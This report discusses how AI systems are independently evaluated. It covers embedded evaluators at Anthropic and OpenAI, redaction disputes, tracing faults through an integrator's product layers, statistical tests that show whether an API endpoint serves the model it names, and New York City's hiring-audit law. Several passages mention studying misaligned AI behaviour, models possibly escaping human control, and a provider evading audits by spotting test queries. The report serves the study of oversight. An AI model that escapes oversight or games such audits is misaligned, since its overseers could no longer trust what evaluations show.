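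Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was to be Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will red-team models, assess their alignment and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture directly, though Anthropic says the money should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. Anthropic expected METR to use its own funding.

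The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, supports embedded assessment if it meets certain minimum conditions. In a public letter in September, evaluators asked for control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. They also said that evaluators should not be owned or governed by a frontier AI company, have other significant business with one, or accept payment that depends on their findings. More than 200 researchers have signed the letter, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton.

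Accenture does not seem to meet the condition on other business, because of its promotional work for Anthropic. A fixed fee for the evaluation would not change that. METR appears to meet all three conditions on ownership, business and payment, but critics such as David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, question its independence because of its personal ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, which the conditions do not cover.

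Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Clubic points out that this is hard to reconcile with paying Accenture. Taken literally, the ban on operational dependence would also exclude METR's team, which works in Anthropic's offices on Anthropic's hardware.

### Redactions in practice

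METR published two reports on Anthropic in November that show how much a developer may redact. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It interviewed staff and examined data on training, computing power and unreleased models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR considered this figure very uncertain and said the true one could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

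Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from this study. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Redactions had mattered much less in May, when METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered four developers. That report stated that, except where noted, the developers had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

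Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing exactly what drives the acceleration would help other developers go faster and so worsen the risks METR worries about. He also said the study was separate from Anthropic's embedded evaluators. The study therefore does not show how the narrower redaction rights in the October agreement will work.

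The redactions did not prevent METR from disagreeing with Anthropic. In the second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models had been low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The less readers can rely on expert judgement, the more the missing evidence matters. Investors accept a short opinion from a financial auditor partly because accountants broadly agree on how to reach one. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to escape human control. She therefore wants the evidence itself to be public. The November study supports her case, because much of the redacted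 evidence had several plausible interpretations and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure what to make of it. Another competent evaluator might have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders can't check this without seeing the redacted evidence.

### OpenAI's pilots

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access" in September. The agreements OpenAI announced in November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire offer much less. METR will study misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run, but OpenAI acknowledges that the work is narrower than METR had proposed. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests.

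Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers. This is closer to contract work than to independent evaluation, even if Goodfire also publishes some findings. The AI commentator Zvi notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that none of the four organisations will check whether OpenAI follows its safety practices and commitments.

The table compares five of the arrangements at the two companies.

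| Evaluator and host | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, with access like that of internal risk assessors | No veto. Narrow redactions that METR can dispute in public |
| Faculty at Anthropic | More limited than METR's | More limited than METR's |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review of the chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Anthropic must approve |
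| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, with selected models, tests and staff | No public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |

The rules about talking to employees are especially strict. If someone not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

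A confirmation rule helps keep rumours out of a report, but conversations are most useful for learning what the documents leave out, which evaluators often cannot establish any other way. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also said that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees.

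OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work as an essential part of the agreement. That right helps readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report, though it does not widen Apollo's access.

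### The dismissals at OpenAI

Employees may have another reason to be careful about what they tell evaluators. OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers who had been closely involved with METR's report on the Hugging Face incident. Zvi says the ostensible reason was that they shared information inappropriately during an outside collaboration on safety, and leaves open whether the dismissals were justified.

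All three researchers have criticised the November arrangements as a retreat from Altman's promise, and say they make it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants to hide. One, Mikita Balesni, said that in the week he left, outside auditors were negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why this was necessary when Altman had already promised much more, and nobody had a good answer.

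A company is entitled to enforce confidentiality, and an evaluator's visit does not give every employee permission to disclose everything. The dismissed researchers also have a personal dispute with OpenAI, which is a reason for caution about their account. Still, their criticism of the access rules does not depend on who was right about the dismissals, because the rules are public. Even if OpenAI acted fairly, other employees may decide it is safer to say nothing, and protecting only the evaluators from retaliation would not solve this.

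### Bank examiners and Boeing engineers

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, because a bank knows its own risks better than any outsider does. Clubic notes that Anthropic admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that US bank examiners have a legal right to enter, so a bank can't remove them, whereas METR has access because Anthropic agreed to provide it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs adds that large banks get whole teams of examiners with rotating staff, while he expects METR's six people to spend most of their time keeping up with the company's documents.

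Legal powers have not always kept bank examiners independent. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to review its supervision of banks. His 2009 report described supervisors who were too deferential to the banks. One person he interviewed claimed to have seen "capture", in which supervisors adopt the outlook of the companies they supervise, within three weeks of starting the job. Beim relied on interviews and did not compare resident examiners with visiting ones, so his report can't show how much of the deference came from working inside the banks.

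This is still a reason to be cautious about continuous assessment. A team that stays for years will understand the developer's systems better, but it may grow close to the people it assesses. Rotating the staff would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn the systems.

US law also imposes a one-year wait before certain senior examiners can take paid work at a bank they supervised. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* cites this rule when it discusses trade secrets, and suggests a similar waiting period before evaluators join a developer's competitors. That would protect the developer's secrets, but to protect the evaluator's independence, the waiting period has to cover jobs at the host developer too. If it covered only competitors, an evaluator who wanted a job in the industry would have even more reason to impress the host.

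The ties are much closer at Boeing, where the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, authorises some employees to do certification work on its behalf while they remain on Boeing's payroll. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, the transportation committee of the US House of Representatives investigated. Its 2020 report described conflicts of interest in this arrangement and cases in which the authorised employees knew of safety concerns but did not pass them on to the FAA. It also cited a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of the authorised employees who responded had perceived undue pressure.

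METR's staff are in a better position than those employees because Anthropic does not pay them or decide their promotions. Faculty's staff also have an outside employer, but one that Anthropic pays and does other business with. But Boeing's system was stronger than either arrangement at Anthropic in one way, because the FAA could ground an aircraft or refuse to certify it, and it did ground the 737 MAX after the second crash. METR can publish a finding that a model is dangerous, but it cannot stop Anthropic from using the model.

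## Testing a system through its deployer or integrator

METR's staff at Anthropic can study a model where its developer builds and runs it. The hypothetical bank is buying a finished product, and its evaluator sees little more than the questions and the replies. Between the evaluator and the model are several pieces of software belonging to the integrator, the developer or the bank itself, and any of them can make a good answer worse or hide a bad one.

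### One question, eight layers

Suppose customers have six months from the bank's final letter to take a complaint to the ombudsman. On 10 October, a test customer with a letter dated 4 May asks whether there is still time. The assistant replies that it is too late, although the deadline is 4 November.

The product's routing software first chooses which model will answer. The integrator might send short questions to a small model and long ones to a large model to save money, or switch to a backup when the main model is busy. The evaluator sees a single assistant and can't tell which model replied. If the small model got the date wrong, tests of the large one will never reproduce the fault, and the integrator could fix it by changing the routing rule.

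The integrator also places a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, ahead of every question. The prompt may omit today's date, so the model has to guess it, or it may include an instruction to discourage customers from going to the ombudsman. An evaluator who can't read or remove the prompt can't tell whether a reply came from an instruction or from the model's own tendencies.

A search tool then adds passages from the bank's documents, and one of these might be an old leaflet that gives a three-month limit. If the model repeats that limit, the fault lies in the documents or the search. If the tool finds the right leaflet and the model misreads it, the fault lies in the model. The customer gets the same wrong reply either way, so the evaluator needs to see the retrieved passage to know which happened.

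Connectors let the assistant fetch data from other systems, such as the date of the final letter from the bank's case files. A British system might store 4 May as 04/05, which a connector built for American dates would read as 5 April. The deadline would then fall on 5 October, and the model's reply would be correct for the date it received. The evaluator doesn't see that date. The fault also wouldn't appear on a staging copy that supplies invented customer records in the format the connector expects.

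The model can also change. Its developer may update it without changing its name, or the hosting company may run a compressed copy. If the wrong reply first appears after an update, the new version may be worse at dates, or the integrator's old prompt may not suit it. To find out which, the evaluator would have to run both versions with the same prompt, but customers of a finished product can rarely choose the version.

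Filters check the question before it reaches the model and the reply before it reaches the customer. A filter might block the question because it resembles a request for legal advice, and the evaluator could mistake this for a refusal by the model. Filters can also make a bad model look good. If the model gets 10% of deadlines wrong and the filter catches nine in ten of those errors, the evaluator sees a fault rate of 1%, the same as for an unfiltered model that gets 1% wrong. If the integrator then removes the filter, the fault rate rises to 10%.

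Post-processing software may then shorten or translate the reply. The model might correctly write "you would be too late after 4 November", and the software might cut this to "you would be too late". An evaluator who couldn't see the raw reply would blame the model for the error.

Logging determines whether anyone can trace a fault later. A log with only the question and the final reply is no help. The evaluator needs the router's choice, the prompt and model versions, the retrieved passages, the connector's data, the raw reply and a record of what each filter did, along with some assurance that nobody has changed those records.

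### Tracing a fault to the model or the product

An evaluator with access to every layer can change one layer while keeping the others fixed. For example, it could ask the assistant 100 deadline questions with its current model and then with an alternative, testing each model first on a tidy set of documents and then on the bank's real, contradictory ones.

| Wrong replies per 100 | Tidy documents | Real documents |
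|---|---|---|
| Current model | 2 | 20 |
| Alternative model | 2 | 5 |

Tidying the bank's documents would remove 18 of the current product's 20 faults, and changing the model would remove 15. Either change alone would fix at least 13 of the same faults, so there is no single correct share of the blame to assign to the model. The integrator and the bank can each truthfully blame the other, because the bank's documents are messy and the integrator chose a model that handles messy documents badly.

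An evaluator who sees only the finished product learns just one number from this table, the 20. That is enough for the committee to postpone the launch, and the committee should not wait for a diagnosis before doing so. But it can't tell from that number who should fix the fault or whether the fix would still work after the next model update.

The evaluator can run a limited check without the integrator's help by putting the same question and documents to the model through the developer's own interface. If the model makes the same mistake there, the fault probably doesn't depend on the integrator's software. A correct answer is harder to interpret, because the product may use a different model version, different settings or a prompt the evaluator has never seen.

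### A model tested alone

Testing only the model would make faults easier to attribute, but the results could poorly predict how the product performs. Suppose a model solves 60% of a set of puzzles with one harness and 97% of the same set with another.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. The first harness in this example does not favour any developer, so its score suits like-for-like comparisons. The second has extra features, designed by the model's developer, to manage the model's context (the text it can draw on at any moment). The 37-percentage-point gap therefore reflects the software around the model.

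A buyer comparing models from several developers needs the neutral score. A safety evaluator who wants to know what the model could do with skilled users would badly underestimate its abilities by looking only at the 60%. The bank could not learn from either score how the model performs inside the complaints assistant, which has its own software and a different task.

A buyer can learn more about a product by testing it on the buyer's own data. *Aival Evaluate, Aival Analysis Lab*, a supplier's description on the UK government's website, explains how hospitals can do this for software that reads medical scans. The service compares products on a hospital's images and breaks down the results by patient group and type of scanner. It doesn't need the model's architecture or training data.

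This approach requires vendors to provide results on the hospital's images before the sale. The supplier has found that vendors are willing to do this when the customer asks, which suggests that a buyer should ask before signing. But if the vendor runs the images itself, the hospital must trust that it used the ordinary product and didn't improve the output afterwards.

### Whether an endpoint serves the model it names

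Researchers have measured one hidden change, the substitution of one model for another, in some detail. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes several forms of substitution, any of which can happen by accident. A provider may serve a smaller model from the same family, a model from a different family, a version fine-tuned with extra training, or a quantized copy, which stores the model's numbers less precisely so that it costs less to run.

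Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat detection as a statistical comparison. The auditor collects replies to the same prompts from the endpoint and from a trusted reference copy. For each pair of replies to a prompt, it counts the positions at which both have the same character. Let *R* be the average count for two replies from the reference, *E* for two from the endpoint, and *B* for one of each. The test then estimates

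*R* + *E* − 2*B*.

If both sources are the same model, replies from different sources match as often as replies from the same source, and the result is close to zero. A large positive number means the sources differ. To set the threshold, the auditor runs the same calculation on two sets of replies that both come from the reference. In trials on models that the researchers had quantized or watermarked, a version of the test that compared tokens (words or parts of words) had a median detection rate of 77.4% with about ten replies per prompt.

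Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 endpoints that nine companies offered for Meta's Llama models in summer 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. Eleven endpoints differed from the weights Meta had published, even though the researchers accepted two levels of numerical precision as faithful. The output of one Perplexity endpoint differed from the real Llama model's about as much as the output of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. That doesn't prove Perplexity had swapped the model, because quantization, watermarks and badly implemented settings can also change the output. Only two of the nine companies disclosed changes of this kind.

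One of the researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The team disclosed this in the paper and said it had not shared its work with Together or any other provider before publication. It also released its code and a large set of replies, so sceptical readers don't have to rely on the declaration alone.

Unofficial resellers raise greater doubts. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 "shadow APIs", services that resell access to well-known models without documenting where they get it. These services appeared in 187 academic papers. The researchers tested 24 endpoints from three of the services against model fingerprints, characteristic patterns in a model's replies. Eleven failed, and another three deviated substantially from the official models.

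The differences could be large enough to reverse a conclusion. On MedQA, a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. Harmfulness scores moved in both directions, so a safety study run through these services could overstate or understate the real model's dangers. Zhang and colleagues caution that a difference in behaviour doesn't show what caused it, and that a fingerprint match is evidence of substitution but not proof. Their results also cover only three services, chosen partly for popularity.

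*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) points out that a dishonest provider could recognise an audit by its specially constructed queries and send only those to the genuine model. Audit queries should therefore look like ordinary traffic. Likewise, the bank's evaluator should make test complaints look like real ones if the integrator could otherwise tell them apart.

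Honest providers choose their own randomness settings, discourage repeated words or add a default system prompt, usually without saying so. An auditor who compares their replies with those from a single reference setup may therefore accuse them of cheating. *API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tries to distinguish these choices from the use of a substitute model for a small share of replies.

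Its method uses a local copy of the claimed model to measure how surprising each reply is. At each token, *s* is the actual surprise, *H* is the surprise the model would expect from its own output, and *σ*² is the variance. The score for a reply is

*z* = Σ(*s* − *H*) / √Σ*σ*².

The auditor adjusts only the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, until the scores are centred as closely as possible on zero. This corrects for most changes that affect every reply. The auditor then counts the replies with *z* above 3 and flags the endpoint if there are more than honest setups normally produce.

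With 200 requests, *API-TAIL* detected a 10% substitution rate at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. The audit costs less than 16 cents in provider charges. Adapted versions of the two earlier tests detected no substitution at that rate after the researchers allowed for the same honest variation. The company designed both its own method and the adaptations, so the comparison needs independent confirmation.

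When an endpoint replaced some Qwen replies with ones from the previous version, hosted on the developer's own platform, the audit caught none of the 10% substitutions under ordinary user settings, even with 400 requests. In a Gemma test, the audit caught every 10% substitution by a smaller-running relative of the model, but its false-alarm rate reached 6.9% for the worst honest endpoint. Suppose 10 of 100 endpoints cheat in that way and the other 90 all have that false-alarm rate. The audit would flag the 10 cheats and about 6 honest providers. A flag therefore justifies questioning a provider, but is weak grounds for cancelling its contract.

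This method needs the weights of the claimed model, which rules it out for most leading commercial models. Gao and colleagues' test can instead compare an endpoint's current replies with its earlier ones. The bank's evaluator could compare the staging copy with the live service in the same way. If they differed, the committee wouldn't know which layer had changed, but it would know that customers might not be getting the product that was tested.

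### The operator's data

Outside tests can show a difference, but the operator usually holds the information that would explain it. The organisation with the fullest logs and the best knowledge of how people use a system also has an interest in the result. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this the access-independence tension in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*.

Lin and colleagues' main example is self-driving cars. One study compared crashes over 7.14 million miles of driverless Waymo rides with benchmarks for human drivers. The comparison needed mileage data, which public crash databases lack. Waymo had that data, but its own cars were being assessed. Lin and colleagues would still let operators do such work, but would have them disclose their definitions, choice of benchmark and methods, and would have outsiders repeat the analysis where possible.

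Disclosure helps, but an outsider who knows how the operator defines a crash still can't check whether it counted every one. How much an auditor can check depends on the form of the data. *Access Denied* (2025) considers one arrangement in which the auditor can't query the model and receives only totals of right and wrong outputs for each demographic group. In another, people donate their own records, so the auditor has individual data but neither the model nor its outputs. An auditor with only totals can recalculate an error rate but can't tell whether someone left out awkward cases before adding them up.

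Operators also collect data for purposes other than evaluation. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report disengagements, which are occasions when the automated system stopped driving. The state's motor vehicle department says these reports are meant to record each company's activity, not to compare companies. One company may test on quiet streets and another in a city centre. National crash reports can be incomplete, unverified or duplicated, and they don't adjust for how far each company's cars drive. If one company has 10 crashes in a million miles and another has 20 in four million, the second has twice as many crashes but half the crash rate.

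The complaints assistant would have a similar problem. Suppose it sends 40,000 replies in a month and the integrator logs 12 customer reports of wrong answers. The log shows only that 12 customers reported an error. An evaluator can't infer a fault rate of 0.03% from it, because customers who wrongly believe that their deadline has passed have no reason to report anything. Nor can the evaluator conclude that the assistant is better than a rival's, since the rival may get harder complaints or make errors easier to report.

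Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract" that begins with the claim and works back to the data needed to support it. It would specify five things:

- the capability in question and the outcome that represents it;
- the number of opportunities for that outcome to occur;
- the users and conditions that the claim covers;
- how the operator records and classifies events;
- who controls the data and the comparison.

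For the deadline claim, this would mean checking a random sample of replies against the customers' letters, whether or not anyone complained. The integrator would have to start keeping the necessary records before launch, because data that was never stored can't be recovered. The proposal is a position paper and has not been trialled. The integrator would also control much of the data, so the committee would still need someone else to repeat at least part of the analysis.

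### What an evaluation boundary must record

Even sound evidence applies only to the arrangement that produced it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply to a defined service or decision process, not to a developer, model family or brand in general. The record they propose might look like this for the bank's evaluation.

| What to record | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| System and version | The staging release, with the exact model, host, system prompt and search settings |
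| Purpose and conditions | Answers written complaints about current accounts. Excludes phone calls and refunds |
| People | Customers who write in fluent English, and the bank's complaints staff |
| Human authority | Staff decide every complaint that the assistant flags |
| Data and tools | Tidy sample documents and invented customer records |
| Controls | The integrator's content filters, switched on |
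| Left out | The routing rule, the live case files and the bank's real documents |

The last row would probably be more useful to the committee than the headline result, because it shows that the evaluator never tested the conditions most likely to produce the wrong deadline.

A second bank might buy the same assistant from the same integrator and ask to reuse the report, but its documents, connectors and customers would be different. In the earlier example, changing only the documents raised the number of wrong replies from 2 to 20 in 100. An update to the model or another part of the product could have a similar effect at the first bank, so Kalkar and colleagues want a fresh review after such changes.

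Repeating every test for every customer would be expensive, and some evidence may reasonably carry over. If the model, prompt and filters are identical, the second bank might accept tests of how the assistant calculates a deadline from a correct date. It should still test its own documents and connectors, and the complete product, because combining the parts can cause faults. The integrator should have to show that the shared parts are identical.

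### New York City's hiring law

Kalkar and colleagues note that the same model may screen job applicants and draft emails, and that perhaps only the screening needs independent evaluation. New York City's Local Law 144 has required evaluation of automated hiring tools since July 2023. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the first law in the world to require algorithmic bias audits of commercial products and publication of the results.

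The duties fall on the employers and employment agencies that use the tools, even if a vendor built them. An employer must have a tool independently audited within the year before using it, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) explains that auditors must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not have a contractual or financial interest in the organisations that did.

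The rules are much vaguer about what the auditor can examine. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) observes that the rules leave the auditor to work out how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. An auditor can therefore satisfy the independence rules and still rely on whatever data the vendor or employer provides.

The central measure is the impact ratio. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio is the women's selection rate (40%) divided by the men's (50%), or 0.8. As a rule of thumb, the US federal agencies that enforce employment discrimination law treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

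For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all 116 audits they could find from the law's first 16 months. About 75% of the reports used historical data from real hiring. But the law lets auditors pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that includes data on few or none of its own applicants. Reports on HireVue's tools posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington seemed to share some underlying results. Lawful pooling could explain this, but readers couldn't tell how much each report revealed about the employer that posted it.

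Pooling matters because employers use the same tool differently. For tools that score candidates, the audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median, while an employer may interview only the highest scorers. A correctly calculated audit figure can therefore miss a disparity in who gets interviewed. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women score above the median, which gives an impact ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews the top 20 candidates, and 14 are men and 6 are women, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.43.

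Another 16% of reports used test data, which the law allows when there is too little historical data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so their results are hardly evidence of how the tool affects real applicants.

Many applicants also don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool selects 40 of 100 known women, and another 20 applicants haven't stated their sex. If all 20 were women, the women's selection rate could be anywhere from 33% to 50%, depending on how many of the 20 were selected. Against a men's rate of 50%, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.67 to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that disclosed how many applicants had missing demographic data, and found that 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. They accept that these applicants are unlikely to all belong to a single group. If they resembled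 the known applicants, the figure would fall to 28%.

Evidence on compliance is hard to interpret. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) reports that only 19 audits appeared in the first six months. Gerchick and colleagues found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, although an industry report says more than 98% use software to track applicants. Not all of that software falls under the law, and employers have wide discretion to decide whether theirs does. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer broke the law or decided that it didn't apply, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

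In interviews by Groves and colleagues, summarised by Gerchick and colleagues, auditors said they had difficulty getting the data they needed. They also worried that the loose rules would let employers choose flattering data or comply only on paper. Published audits don't usually state what access the auditor had, so readers can't tell which ones had this problem.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller called enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's consumer and worker protection department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential cases. The department had not consulted the city's technology office or used its own formal workbook. Enforcement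 also depended on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department.

The 17 cases were potential breaches, and rechecking published documents can't show whether a tool discriminates. Gujarat's back-checkers repeated the measurements. New York's equivalent would be to recalculate the results from an employer's own applicants, using the cut-off score it applied. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, which DLA Piper says include interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. A demonstration would show inspectors more than a published summary does, but the employer or vendor could still choose the settings and the candidates.

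## Tests run on someone else's infrastructure

An evaluator who chooses the settings and test cases often still depends on a developer, a cloud company or a better-equipped evaluator for computing power, model access, data and money. The supplier can decide how often the test runs and whether anyone can repeat it, even if it leaves the test design to the evaluator.

### Design authority and infrastructure authority

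Adan and colleagues distinguish design authority from infrastructure authority. Evaluators have design authority if they decide what to test, what counts as harm, and how to score the answers and analyse the results. They have infrastructure authority if they control the computing power, data, funding and model access, and no provider can withdraw these at will. The bank's evaluator has only design authority. It wrote the test complaints and chose the grading model, but the integrator can close the staging endpoint at any time.

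Suppose a developer gives a researcher $10,000 in free credits for a year. Each run of her test costs $2,000, and the developer releases a new version of its model every two months. She can afford five runs, so she will miss at least one of the six versions. If she runs the test twice on each version to see how much the results vary, she can cover only two versions, with one run left over. Most versions would then reach the public without the repeated test, even though nobody told her what to test or asked her to change anything she wrote.

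Real programmes have similar terms. Amazon's research credits last 12 months, and OpenAI and Anthropic grant access project by project, so researchers must apply again for new work. Adan and colleagues found no programme with long-term access that renews automatically, and found that none of the commercial providers discloses its rules on what researchers may publish. A researcher therefore can't tell in advance whether a harsh finding will count against the next application.

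That uncertainty may be enough to make her cautious. Adan and colleagues draw on Meredith Whittaker's argument that researchers who depend on industry infrastructure are under implicit pressure to avoid findings that could end their access. They don't describe a project that lost its credits in this way. But METR and Redwood's admission about their OpenAI report shows that worry about future access can affect what evaluators write, even without a threat.

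High costs can also change the kind of work that outsiders do. When OpenAI launched its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know whether a malicious user could train them to be dangerous in biology or cybersecurity. Testing this took a lot of extra training, so OpenAI invited outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work. The assessors could recommend improvements to a weak method, but they couldn't learn what a separate team with its own training runs would have found.

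### Twelve African projects

Adan and colleagues' framework, PAAI, has four dimensions. Power covers who holds design and infrastructure authority. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get resources, including eligibility, duration and restrictions. Adequacy covers whether the resources allow a rigorous test and whether the test suits the places where people use the system. Independence covers whether evaluators can choose their targets, publish freely, keep testing new models and probe hard without risking their access. AEF-1 sets minimum conditions for an individual evaluation, whereas PAAI is used to assess whether an evaluator could obtain and keep such conditions.

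The framework then sorts evaluators by the authority they hold. Those with neither type are in "extractive collaboration", where they contribute labour or data to other people's evaluations. In "dependent innovation", evaluators design a test but don't control the resources to run or sustain it. In "constrained independence", they lead the design and control at least some of the infrastructure, but lack the resources to do more. In "execution without design", they run tests that others designed.

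To apply the framework, the researchers searched public documents for African AI evaluation projects between November 2022 and December 2025. They found more than 200 sources, assessed 47 in detail and included 12 projects. Three researchers coded each project separately and settled disagreements by discussion.

| Projects | Who controlled the design | Who controlled the infrastructure | Independence of African participants |
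|---|---|---|---|
| Sunbird AI (speech recognition) and SAfriSenti (sentiment in tweets) | African teams | African teams | High |
| Lelapa AI (a small language model) | African team | African team, in part | Partial |
| Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench (language benchmarks) | African teams | Others | Partial |
| Kenya's part in a joint test of AI agents | Shared | Others | Minimal |
| Kenya's part in a joint multilingual test | Others | Others | None |
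| Two medical studies led from the United States and Spain | Others | Others | Not assessed |
| A critique of a medical benchmark and a review of AI in African universities | African-led teams | None used | Only for the critique and the review |

Control over test design alone never gave evaluators more than partial independence. Uhura is the clearest example. Masakhane, a community of African researchers, translated two English benchmarks into six African languages and tested OpenAI and Anthropic models through the companies' interfaces. OpenAI supplied free credits and employed several of the co-authors. The team published independently, but it saw only the models' inputs and outputs, and either company could have ended its access.

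Controlling the infrastructure need not be expensive. For SAfriSenti, South African universities labelled more than 115,000 tweets in five languages on their own computers and paid cloud services, without any dedicated funding. The main constraint was reliance on volunteers. But the Spanish study shows that cheap hardware isn't enough. Its researchers used a single standard graphics card to train a model to read fetal ultrasound scans, then tested it on scans that hospitals in five African countries had collected. Ten people from African institutions were co-authors, but the paper credits them only with collecting images. Adan and colleagues conclude that a lack of expertise, institutional capacity and authority, rather than a lack of hardware, kept the hospitals from evaluating the model.

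Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the link between infrastructure and independence is partly true by definition, because a team that can't run its own tests could hardly get a high grade. The coding also favours some kinds of funding. It counts a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource while the grant lasts, which is how Sunbird earned its high grade. A foundation has less reason than a developer to punish an unwelcome finding, but its grants also run out.

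Another coding choice looks inconsistent. The stated rule counts provider credits as partial infrastructure authority, but the table lists Uhura, AfroBench and IrokoBench, which all used such credits, as having none. Changing this would not affect the main finding, because Lelapa had partial authority and still had only partial independence. The researchers' reliance on public documents is a more serious limit, since these rarely disclose private contract terms. Because they studied so few projects, they call their result a documented pattern, not a statistical one.

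### Kenya and Canada in the joint tests

A shortage of money and equipment might explain the African results. To check, Adan and colleagues examined three joint exercises held in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025 by an international network of government AI safety institutes, most of them in rich countries. The network has ten members, and the United States missed the third exercise, which leaves 29 records, one for each institute in each exercise it joined. Seven records don't list the institute's role, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders.

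Every institute that led an exercise, or part of one, also ran models in it. Only five of the other 14 documented roles involved running a model. One of the five belonged to the EU AI Office, the study's example of an organisation that ran tests without designing them. It ran cybersecurity tests in July 2025 but contributed no new tasks or scoring methods.

Kenya's institute took a larger part in the design over time. In February 2025 it annotated the Kiswahili replies and wrote the analysis of them, while Singapore ran the tests and built the scoring tools. In July the Kenyan institute wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and France's was the only other institute without a leading role to write any. Singapore still ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and led the scoring and analysis. Kenyan staff are co-authors of the report, but Adan and colleagues found no documented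 right for Kenya to run the tasks again or reuse the tools.

Canada had a similar role. It translated and analysed Cantonese and Farsi material and helped analyse the cybersecurity results, but there is no record of it running a model. National income therefore can't fully explain who ran the tests. Either country may have chosen to specialise, but the documents don't show whether it did. If Canada preferred language work, its role is weak evidence about its independence, because it could probably pay for its own tests. Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate, but there is no public record of it having dedicated computing power.

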